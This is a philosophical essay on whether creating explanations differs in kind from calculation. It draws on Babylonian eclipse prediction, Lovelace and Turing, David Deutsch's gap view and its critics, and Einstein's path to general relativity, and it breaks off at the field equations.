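# Calculation and the creation of explanatory knowledge: a difference in kind or a continuum?

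## What is being compared

Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of what exists and how it works, as opposed to rules that only predict or only get a job done. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how anyone acquires it. Some, most notably the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, hold that creating a new explanation differs in kind from calculating, so no amount of extra speed, memory or practice at calculation would be enough to do it (the gap view). Others hold that discovery consists of ordinary computational steps, and that a machine working out a table and a scientist proposing a theory differ only in degree (the continuum view). The debate goes back at least to the 1840s. It became practical when AI systems began to produce results in mathematics and science, because the two sides expect different things of such systems.

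### Tables and shadows

Babylonian astronomers could date a lunar eclipse years in advance by a method that requires no knowledge of what an eclipse is. The method uses the Saros, a period of 223 lunar months (about 18 years and 11 days) after which eclipses recur. Brack-Bernsen and Steele reconstruct it in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*. Possible eclipses are usually six months apart and occasionally five. If one Saros contains *a* gaps of six months and *b* gaps of five, then 6*a* + 5*b* = 223, and the solution with the fewest five-month gaps is *a* = 33 and *b* = 5, which gives 38 possible eclipses. Their dates fill one column of a table, and each new column lists the dates one Saros later, so the table can be extended for centuries. One row, for example, includes the eclipses of 9 April 731 BC, 19 April 713 BC and 1 May 695 BC. A tablet whose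 observations end in 576 BC marks the same possible months as this scheme, so astronomers were using the scheme by about then.

They could also calculate the hour. A Saros lasts 6,585 days plus some hours, and this excess varies. One surviving tablet lists the excess year by year over 18 years. It rises in steps of 20 minutes from 6 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes, then falls by the same steps. Brack-Bernsen and Steele find that functions of this sort fit the real variation very well.

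The other way to deal with eclipses is to explain them. A lunar eclipse happens when the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon, and a solar eclipse happens when the Moon's shadow falls on the Earth. The Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees to the plane of the Earth's orbit around the Sun, so at most full moons the Moon passes above or below the shadow. The three bodies can line up only near the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses that plane. The Sun reaches one of those points about every 173 days, slightly less than six lunar months, which is why eclipses are usually six months apart and occasionally five. The explanation also lets us work out what would happen if the Moon's orbit were different. With no tilt, for example, there would be a lunar eclipse every month. Nobody could learn that from the Babylonian table, however long it was, because it contains only dates for the actual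 orbit.

The same account explains a failure of the table. Some predicted eclipses never appeared, in some cases because the Moon was below the horizon at the time, according to *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Someone who knows about shadows on a round Earth can understand that such an eclipse took place and that people elsewhere saw it, while someone with only the table would count it as a miss.

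Calculation and explanation are different, but in practice they are mixed. *Studies in Babylonian Lunar Theory* describes a later and far richer Babylonian theory, with mathematical models of the Moon's changing speed and of the drift of the crossing points. The theory gave the size and direction of eclipses too. Predicting eclipses from the shadow account also takes arithmetic. Edmond Halley needed both the geometry and a great deal of calculation to predict the total solar eclipse of 1715 with an accuracy almost nobody had reached before.

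### Calculation, prediction, explanation

Calculation is carrying out a specified procedure on given inputs, as when a scribe reads along a row of the table. A prediction is a statement of what an observation will show, and it can come from either the table or the shadow. An explanation is an account of what is there and how it works that shows why the observations are as they are.

Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool and deny that explanation adds anything if the theory already gives the right answers. On that view, the shadow geometry that explains eclipses is just a better table for predicting them. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, follow Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper in rejecting instrumentalism. They see it in the physicists' advice to "shut up and calculate" about quantum theory. They also associate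 it with current AI, which in their view helps scientists as a calculator does but formulates no explanations of its own. This claim about AI needs evidence from AI systems, because it does not follow from the definitions of calculation and explanation.

A second set of terms concerns inference. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce a way of sorting inferences by what goes in and what comes out:

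- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. Eclipses recur after 223 months, and there was one on 9 April 731 BC, so expect another on 19 April 713 BC.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule: from a pile of dated eclipses to the period of 223 months.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would account for it. The full Moon sometimes goes dark; perhaps the Earth is blocking the Sun's light.

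Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Abduction, as Zahavy defines it, covers two rather unequal feats, because it can yield either a case under a known rule or "a new Rule". A doctor who sees a rash and infers measles already has measles on her list. Whoever first explained a lunar eclipse as the Earth's shadow had to think of the Earth as a body in space between the Sun and the Moon. Evidence that a machine can infer a case under a known rule is weak evidence that it can come up with a new one.

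The scheme is also contested, because Popper denied that scientists arrive at theories by induction at all. The editor's introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, summarizes the Popperian position as the view that theories are "bold conjectures", which scientists test against evidence but do not derive from it. On this account, the Babylonian who found the 223-month period guessed it and checked the guess.

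The most troublesome ambiguity is between a narrow and a wide sense of "calculation". In the narrow sense, it is what the scribe does and the theorist does not. In the wide sense, it is everything a computer does, because every program is a specified procedure running on given inputs. This includes training a neural network, which is usually classed as induction. If a computer someday invents a theory as good as general relativity, it will have done so by calculating in the wide sense. Saying that computers "only calculate" therefore doesn't show that they can't create explanations, unless someone also shows that no procedure, or no procedure of a certain sort, produces new ones.

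### What a computer could do in principle

The main reason for doubting that anyone can show this for all procedures is that computers are universal. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains this universality. A digital computer has a store, a unit that performs simple operations, and a control that ensures the computer carries out a table of instructions in the right order. It does what a human clerk could do with a rule book and unlimited paper. The behaviour of any machine that moves by distinct steps between distinct states can also be written as a table, which gives the next state for each combination of state and input. With that table in its store, the computer can mimic the machine. Apart from differences in speed and memory, all digital computers are therefore in a sense equivalent, and nobody needs to build a new machine for each new task.

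Turing conceded that the nervous system does not work in discrete steps. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) stated as a principle of physics that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, who had reached a notion of computability equivalent to Turing's in the 1930s. Deutsch noted that classical physics and Turing's machine do not satisfy this strong version of the principle, since classical quantities vary continuously and the machine works in discrete steps, so he proposed a quantum version of the machine. That need not mean that a mind requires a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can reproduce whatever a quantum computer does, though sometimes extremely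 slowly.

Because a brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that some program on a universal computer could do what a brain does, including creating explanations. Deutsch concluded in an essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, "must be possible". People who expect AGI from present methods accept the same argument, so Deutsch, the most prominent defender of the gap view, agrees with most defenders of the continuum view on this point. They could all be wrong, because the principle is a claim about physics, and a physical process that no computer can reproduce would refute it. The philosopher John Searle has objected that describing the mind as a program is one more metaphor, like earlier comparisons of minds to steam engines and telegraph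 systems. Deutsch replies that universality, unlike a metaphor, follows from known physical law.

However, a computation that is possible in principle may be infeasible in practice. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the gaps between feasible and infeasible computations are so vast that we have to treat them as qualitative. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. A program that printed all of those books would print the correct theory of gravity in one of them, but nobody would say the program had discovered it, because all the work of discovery lies in finding the right book. Aaronson also describes a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could quickly find any proof of up to a given length. Gödel wrote that such a machine could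 completely replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions, though he excepted the postulation of axioms in a footnote.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The best-known statement that machines cannot discover comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

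Read with the rest of her notes, Lovelace's claim is more careful than it sounds alone. She thought the engine could work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, as long as the series of operations was known. In her example, of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had calculated for the disturbances of the Moon's motion, fourteen disagreed even in sign, and only 101 of the others matched exactly. The engine would remove the errors in working. She thought it might also compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations of pitched sounds in a suitable form. And she expected it to affect science indirectly, because people who recast mathematics for a machine would come to see the subject in new ways. But she denied that the engine could do the analysis itself, which a person had to supply.

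Turing began his answer to Lovelace by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her evidence gave her no reason to believe the machines of her day could think for themselves. But the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could mimic any step-by-step machine. If some such machine can think for itself, he argued, then the engine could too.

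Next he considered the version in which a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked who can be sure that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. He also rejected the claim that machines can never surprise anyone, because they often surprised him. He thought people believed this claim because they wrongly assumed that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. People who assume this also come to see no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences".

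The argument from universality is conditional, and leaves open whether anyone can write the program. The point about seeds fairly shifts the burden of proof to those who take human originality for granted. The argument from surprise seems the weakest of the three as a reply to Lovelace, since the thousandth digit of a number may surprise the person who computes it without explaining anything. Turing did not expect to silence his critic, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Later in the paper he compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In most minds, as in a pile below the critical size, an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" and proposed building a machine that learns as a child does.

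### Four claims

"Machines cannot discover" and "machines can discover" are both too vague to test. Behind them stand four claims:

- (a) Discovery is not computable. No program could do it.
- (b) It is computable, but only by a kind of program that nobody knows how to write.
- (c) Present systems lack one identifiable component.
- (d) There is one scale, and systems have more or less of the same ability.

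The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds (a). He argues from Gödel's theorem that human mathematical understanding goes beyond any program, and he suggests that its source is undiscovered physics in the brain. Deutsch thinks this implausible. A single clear case of a program on an ordinary computer creating a new explanation that nobody fed to it would refute (a). The failures of existing programs do little to support (a), because we would expect the same failures if the right program simply hadn't been written yet.

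Deutsch holds (b). In the 2012 essay he wrote that the functionality of an AGI is "qualitatively different" from that of any other program, and that the field had made no progress in six decades. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, states more bluntly that progress in AI "is not progress in AGI". His view would be weakened if engineers scaled up methods they already have, with no new idea about how explanations arise, and the system started producing explanations. But Deutsch allows that a single idea may be all that is missing, so a defender could then say that the engineers had hit on that idea without noticing. The claim is therefore testable only if its holders say beforehand which methods count as known.

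Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds (c). In his view, large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have mastered induction and are close to mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He proposes to supply one by connecting them to simulations of the physical world. It would count against his view if a model trained on text alone made the jump, or if a model connected to a simulation still failed to. Researchers have begun to measure abduction directly. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test of inferring hidden hypotheses that explain observed behaviour. If the testers chose the hidden hypotheses themselves, though, finding one is closer to the doctor's diagnosis than to creating a new theory. Zahavy's claim also leaves open the possibility that the missing mechanism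 is an ordinary component that engineers can build, in which case the gap is in text-only models and not in machines in general.

Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, held (d): scientific discovery is problem-solving, and problem-solving is search. A single task on which machines fail is no evidence against this, because the task may lie further along the scale than machines have reached. A long plateau would be evidence against it, if systems kept improving for years at calculation and prediction, with far more computing power, while their record at creating explanations stayed flat. A sudden leap is compatible with a single scale, just as Turing's atomic pile grows by degrees but changes its behaviour at one particular size.

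Most of these tests depend on recognising when a machine has produced a new explanation, which is difficult. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that recent reports of language models deriving new science fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. Outsiders cannot search the training data to check whether the finding was already there. Companies keep updating the models, so nobody can repeat the run. The reports also often omit the transcripts, which readers need to tell how much of the idea the human supplied.

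## Deutsch's case that creating explanations is a different kind of process

Deutsch has given the fullest argument for the gap view. Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, laid the philosophical groundwork. He applied it to AI in the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012) and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), and he has repeated it in later interviews. Put together, the argument has six premises:

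1. Nobody derives a scientific theory from data.
2. People guess theories and then improve them by criticism.
3. Good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that a change to their details spoils what they explain. They also have reach, meaning that they account for cases unlike those they were made for.
4. Any being that can create explanations in this way can in principle explain whatever is explicable.
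5. Creating explanations requires the freedom to choose one's problems and to change one's aims and standards along the way.
6. Today's AI programs pursue aims that other people have fixed.

Deutsch concludes that making such programs better at their tasks brings them no closer to creating explanations. Someone could accept the first three premises, which draw most on Popper, and still reject this conclusion, because those premises are about how science works and don't mention machines.

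### Whether theories come from data

Stars look like dots in the night sky, and astronomers explain them as spheres of hot gas, millions of kilometres across, that turn hydrogen into helium. Deutsch argues that nobody could get from the dots to the spheres by generalising, because no such sphere appears in the observations, so somebody had to think of one first. Even the observation that something has happened repeatedly depends on a theory. We need some optics and geometry to know that a sunrise reflected in a mirror is not a second sunrise, and that the Sun still rises on a cloudy morning.

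The rule that the future will resemble the past doesn't help either, because it doesn't specify in which respects. By the end of 1999, Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars for years beginning with 19 and none for years beginning with 20. He still expected the next year to begin with 20, because he knew how calendars work.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and probability, thought this refuted only a crude sort of induction. In the thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one pointed out that a learner that has seen every year from 1900 to 1999 can work out how the digits carry. Another wrote that people interpret a sequence of dates using everything else they have learned. A commenter who sympathised with Deutsch answered that the size of the data set does not matter if the process behind it changes, and that checking the calendar every second would not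 have helped.

The critics seem right about the calendar. A learner that had watched a car's odometer turn over would have good grounds to expect 2000 to follow 1999. But it would still have to treat the odometer, rather than the thousands of dates beginning with 19, as the relevant precedent. Deutsch thinks we can identify the relevant precedent only with an explanation, while his critics think a rich enough set of hypotheses and enough data would suffice.

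Many of these critics are Bayesians, who hold that learning consists of revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Nobody can fill in the right-hand side without already having thought of H. Deutsch therefore says that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses, or choose among them, but cannot produce a new one. Setting aside some probability for "other hypotheses" does not solve this, because nobody can calculate how likely the evidence is under a hypothesis that nobody has stated. A better reply is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that starts with every hypothesis a computer can express and gives the simpler ones more weight, so the right theory is already on the list. However, no computer can carry out the exact scheme, and a complete list is of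 little use without a quick way to find the right entry, which was Aaronson's point about the set of all possible books.

So the two sides disagree about less than the tone of the debate suggests. Deutsch accepts that some program could create explanations, and the Bayesians accept that no program can search all the hypotheses. They still disagree about whether finding good hypotheses quickly is an engineering problem, as one of the LessWrong critics thought, or requires a new philosophical idea.

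Deutsch also denies that evidence makes theories more probable as Bayesians suppose. According to Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, his recent work includes the Popper–Miller theorem on the limits of inductive probability. Popper and the philosopher David Miller divided a hypothesis, H, into two parts. "H or E" follows from the evidence, E, so they took the other part, "if E, then H", to be what the hypothesis adds. Evidence can never make this added part more probable. Suppose H is "the die shows six" and E is "the die shows an even number". Learning E raises the probability of H from 1/6 to 1/3. But "if the number is even, it is six" is false only when the die shows two or four, so its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In general, the probability of the added part falls by (1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H | E)). The theorem is sound, but a Bayesian can deny that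 "if E, then H" correctly isolates what a hypothesis adds to the evidence.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on what changes when a theory passes a new test. Deutsch regards the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, as the only good explanation available. If a dramatic experiment came out as many-worlds predicts, the theory would still be the only good explanation, but Bayesians could say that its probability had risen. Deutsch answered that the experiment would give people new arguments against rival theories, including some that nobody has thought of yet. His answer identifies a change but doesn't tell anyone how much to bet on the theory.

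### Two explanations of winter

If people guess their theories, most of the guesses will be wrong, so people need a way to find and reject the wrong ones. Popper's answer was conjecture and criticism. People start with a problem, which Deutsch defines as a conflict between ideas. They guess at a solution, look for faults in it by argument and experiment, and guess again. People use experiments to choose between theories they already have.

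Deutsch adds that a guess must be more than testable. A prophet who announces that the Sun will go out next Tuesday has a testable theory, but when Tuesday passes, he picks another date without having learned anything.

Deutsch compares two explanations of winter to show what else is needed. The first is a Greek myth in which Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release, but a magic seed compels Persephone to return to Hades once a year. While she is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold.

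The myth would still account for a yearly winter if a spell or a debt replaced the magic seed. In Deutsch's reversed version, Persephone escaped, and every spring she takes revenge by cooling the caverns of the underworld, which drives their hot air up to the surface as summer. This fits the facts as well as the original does. The Norse version, in which the seasons follow the god Freyr's fortunes in his war against the cold, fits them roughly as well. The Greek myth would also be easy to adjust if a discovery contradicted it. A Greek who learned that Australia is warm while Greece is cold could say that Demeter banishes warmth from her surroundings and that it goes south.

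The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing in the same direction as the Earth goes round the Sun. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Slanting sunlight spreads over more ground and heats it less. At 50 degrees north, the noon Sun is 63.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 16.6 degrees at midwinter. The energy that reaches level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so the ground receives about three times as much at noon in midsummer as at noon in midwinter.

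Varying this account breaks it:

- With a tilt of 10 degrees, the noon Sun would stand at 50 degrees in midsummer and 30 degrees in midwinter. Anyone with a stick and its shadow could refute that.
- With no tilt, there would be no seasons.
- With the Moon in place of the Sun, the account would lose its source of heat, and the Moon's position in the sky doesn't repeat once a year.
- If the axis swung round during the year so that the north always leaned towards the Sun, the Earth would violate what we know about spinning bodies.

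No angle of tilt in the Earth's axis would give both hemispheres winter at the same time. If travellers had found that winter comes to both at once, defenders of the axial-tilt theory would have needed a fundamentally new idea. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* calls good explanations "fragile" in this sense.

The tilt also shows what Deutsch means by reach. Astronomers first proposed it to explain why the Sun's height changes over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat, it also explained the seasons. With no further change, it explained why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, why the tropics have none, and why the summer Sun shines at midnight near the poles. An ancient astronomer who had never left the Mediterranean could have predicted all of this. If he disliked the predictions, he could have said that the seasons follow the tilt only in the known world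 and come at the same times everywhere else. But that would have meant giving up the claim that the tilt causes the seasons, even at home, and would have left him with only a rule of thumb.

Deutsch gives no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, though others have tried to define one. A bigger difficulty for his conclusion is that being hard to vary is a property of the finished explanation, regardless of who or what produced it. If people can recognise this property, perhaps a program could too, and could use it to choose among candidate explanations. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, looked to Deutsch's account for ideas about improving AI, because AI systems at the time struggled to extrapolate beyond their training data, while scientific theories sometimes predict things nobody has observed.

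### Universal explainers

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create an explanation of anything that can be explained. He told Patel that the argument has a hardware half and a software half. The hardware half is that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit what it can run, and people can extend both with machines. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp things that no human could, just as apes don't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if the aliens had a special organ for this, a computer could simulate the organ, and we could add it to ourselves.

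However, a person might follow an alien mind's program by hand, step by step, without understanding any of what the alien understands. Universal computation therefore doesn't guarantee universal understanding. Deutsch responds with his standard for explanations, by which someone who says that a problem is beyond us should explain why. "Our brains can't reach it" could apply to any problem, so it explains nothing. Patel asked what would falsify the theory that people can solve every interesting problem, and Deutsch admitted that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. His argument gives us a good reason not to assume that our understanding has limits, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

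Universality matters to the gap view because it has no degrees. If a being can either explain anything explicable or explain nothing at all, then calculators and physicists are not on a continuum. Deutsch expects AI to reach universality in a jump.

But people seem to differ a great deal in what they can explain. Patel cited a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at its lowest level of literacy, unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, a difference that affects a quarter of the population must lie in software, in what people have learned and want to learn. To join in theoretical physics, he said, they might have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture, as emigrants do. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at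 about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait, unknown to researchers and parents, that leads parents to treat them similarly.

That is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard, since one unknown trait would do as well as another. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, Deutsch said that if every behavioural trait were heritable, this would constrain his idea of universal explainers. He may not need to say this. A slow computer with a small memory is still universal, so people could inherit differences in speed and memory and all be universal explainers. But then what people can explain "in principle" has to include explanations that some of them would need several lifetimes to reach.

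Patel also asked about animals. A cat that wants to get through a door climbs onto a counter and jumps at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like a guess followed by a test, and if it is, creativity comes in degrees. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar places, and that the same program would make another cat do the same thing. But he also says that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two identical copies of it in identical circumstances would behave identically too. The difference between the cat and the AGI must therefore be whether evolution produced the knowledge or the creature created it during its own life.

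### Why Deutsch calls AI the opposite of general intelligence

Chess programs are Deutsch's main example of AI. The possible continuations of a game form a tree far too big to search in full. He writes that every improvement since Turing designed the first chess program in 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to checkmate. A person can also get better at chess, but she can decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or stop. Deutsch thinks the narrowing that makes a program good at chess prevents it from having such ideas. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of his Cambridge talk describes AI, considered as a computer program, as "the opposite of AGI".

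Deutsch has also applied this argument to current AI systems. Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports that he calls them "obedient optimizers" and thinks large language models offer correlations but no explanations. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he writes that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and compares this to the way science begins with seeing a problem.

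"Creative Blocks" gives a separate reason to think that programmers can't simply set explanation as a goal. A programmer can state in advance which outputs of a temperature-conversion program are correct, but she can't list the acceptable new explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, without creating them herself. Deutsch therefore concludes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Creative blocks*, that the ability to create explanations "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can.

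A critic in the other LessWrong thread replied that she needs no list, because she could write a program that generates hypotheses and checks each one against the data. This is fair, since recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. But plenty of bad explanations would pass the check, just as the Persephone myth and its reversal both fit the fact that winter comes once a year. The program would also have to tell good explanations from bad ones, and Deutsch's critics haven't supplied a general procedure for that.

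The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether an explainer has to choose its own goals. He granted that it shouldn't have limits on what it may think about, but saw no reason why people couldn't set it a problem and let it work on its own. Deutsch replied that in 1900 nobody looking for a way to generate more electricity would have expected the answer to involve uranium, so a machine built never to think of uranium would have missed nuclear power. Pinker pointed out that this is an argument for unlimited knowledge, not unlimited goals. Deutsch then said that a creative machine would also have to decide between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and so would need values that it could change.

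I think Pinker makes the stronger argument in this exchange, because a machine could choose among those paths while keeping the single goal of generating electricity.

Eclipses provide a stronger argument for Deutsch. A rough account of the Earth's shadow, without arithmetic, predicts the dates of eclipses less accurately than the Babylonian table does. A program that kept only what improved its predicted dates would therefore discard this account. Someone would keep it only if they cared about a question other than the dates, such as what an eclipse is.

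Patel also objected that newer programs, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, don't get their knowledge from their programmers. AlphaZero started from an almost blank neural network. Patel suggested that if someone trained a similar network on financial history and it made a fortune, the network would have worked out the trades itself. Deutsch accepted that this was possible in chess. But he said that most value in the economy comes from new ideas, such as that people would want a smartphone, and that only an AGI could have come up with that idea. He therefore accepts that a program can find out things its makers didn't know, and his case depends on the claim that it can't decide what is worth finding out.

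### An ability without a known mechanism

Deutsch defines creativity as the capacity to create new explanations. Critics complain that this names the ability without explaining how it works, and he agrees. The essay *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes his 2011 admission that "we do not understand how creativity works". He added that once someone solves that problem, programming an AGI will not be difficult.

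One of the LessWrong critics thought there was no mystery to solve, because creativity is just search guided by experience of similar problems. Another commenter replied that this is correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Deutsch also calls the quest for understanding a search through a space of ideas, but unlike the critic, he holds that the search has no fixed objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that people create and revise as they go.

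Deutsch argues that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter objected that a small addition may work only when combined with much that apes already have. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth would be useless alone. By the same reasoning, AI researchers may have been building components that an AGI will need, in which case progress in AI would be progress towards AGI.

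Not knowing the mechanism also makes it harder to show that a particular system lacks it. A poor record of discoveries isn't enough evidence, given Deutsch's own account of prehistory. He thinks our ancestors were creative for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because they used their creativity to learn existing customs and their cultures suppressed anything new. He also doesn't accept performing well in a test as proof that a system is creative. He can still say that he knows one requirement, the freedom to revise one's aims, without knowing the rest. The case against present systems then depends almost entirely on whether they meet that requirement.

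### Programs that guess and criticise

A language model can write several explanations, look for faults in each, and revise or discard them. This resembles conjecture and criticism closely enough that a follower of Popper should say what the model's process lacks.

One answer, given in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post by an admirer of Deutsch, is that language models remix their training text and do not originate explanations. But Deutsch describes human guessing as rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas with the intention of improving on them. If people also guess by recombining ideas, recombination can't disqualify the machine.

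Deutsch counts a program as creative only if it produces an explanation that solves a problem, so novelty alone is not enough. When Pinker said that he found ChatGPT pretty creative, and mentioned a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

Another possible answer is that models learn differently from people. Pinker observed that a child learns to speak in about three years, while ChatGPT needed the equivalent of 30,000 years of language. He said that children need less because they work out what speakers intend, and Deutsch agreed that children are forming explanations. The comparison suggests that children use information that the model's training leaves out. It is weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because children also see and handle the things people talk about, and a learner that needs more data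 may still reach the same understanding.

The Popperian's best answer is that a model usually criticizes ideas within limits set by a person, who supplies the problem and decides what counts as an improvement. The model can apply Deutsch's standard to an example by pointing out that the Demeter myth would work as well with a magic ring as with a magic seed. A scientist can go further and conclude that the problem was badly posed, or that her field has been judging theories by the wrong standard. Deutsch told Pinker that if someone asked him to solve a problem in physics, he might come back a year later and say that it was insoluble.

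A system trained towards a fixed objective may still be able to do this. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced people who choose their own problems. One of the LessWrong commenters cited evolution as a blind process that had succeeded, and Deutsch agrees that it is the only known case of thought getting started. A model that was given one problem, dropped it for a better one that nobody had suggested, and explained what was wrong with the original would be doing much of what Deutsch says AI programs cannot do.

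## Two further arguments for a gap, from abduction and from Gödel's theorem

Deutsch's case against present AI systems depends on who sets their aims, but two other arguments for a gap do not. Zahavy argues that language models lack a kind of inference called abduction, and that Einstein could not have reached general relativity without it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued from Gödel's theorem that no program can match a human mathematician.

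### Einstein's jump

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Albert Einstein sketched how science works. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe the sketch in *The Socratic PAUSE*. Experience (E), meaning observations and measurements, is at the bottom. Above it are the axioms (A), the basic principles of a theory. Scientists deduce testable statements (S, S′, S″) from the axioms and check them against experience. But Einstein thought no logical path leads up from experience to the axioms, so he drew a jump (J) between them, which scientists make by intuition.

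Zahavy identifies the jump with Peirce's abduction. As Peirce usually stated that inference, one premise is that if a certain hypothesis were true, the surprising fact would be a matter of course. Somebody must therefore have thought of the hypothesis before making the inference. We can use the inference to judge when a guess is worth pursuing, but like Bayes' theorem, it doesn't explain where the guess comes from.

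Zahavy therefore needs a narrower claim than "language models can't do abduction", and The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports one. He concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, which picks the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, as in the doctor's diagnosis of measles. But he thinks they can't invent a cause for which language has no template yet. He calls inventing such a cause, the harder task, "manipulative abduction". The term comes from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, who uses it for thinking by doing, such as working out what would happen by handling objects or imagining handling them.

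### How Einstein found general relativity

General relativity is Zahavy's test case because Einstein had so little data to go on. Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, had been extremely accurate for two centuries. It also contained a coincidence that physicists had checked with great care. A body's inertial mass is how strongly it resists being accelerated, and its gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

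inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × *g*

where *g* is the strength of gravity at that place. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration. Newton confirmed with pendulums that they are equal to about one part in a thousand. By Einstein's time, the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in a billion.

The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly rotates, and it rotates 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's law implies. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers had explained this by an unknown planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. So they supposed that another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury.

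Zahavy argues against the view that discovery consists of compressing data. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. He says a network trained this way to predict the motions of the planets would have had almost no error left to reduce, and could easily have removed the rest by adding a hypothetical planet such as Vulcan, so he thinks nothing in its training would have pushed it towards a new account of space and time.

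In 1907, while writing a review of his special theory of relativity, Einstein began instead from the thought that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Anything the man let go of would fall beside him and seem to float. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist releases objects, they all seem to him to fall with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of, because the floor is accelerating towards them. He can't tell this from gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same within a small enough region, which is now called the equivalence principle.

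It took him eight more years to turn the principle into a theory. In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. By 1913 they had come very close to the right equations, but they rejected them because they believed, wrongly, that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein spent two years defending a worse theory. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third accounted for Mercury's orbit, and the fourth gave the final equations:

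R<sub>ik</sub> − ½ g<sub>ik</sub>R = −κT<sub>ik</sub>

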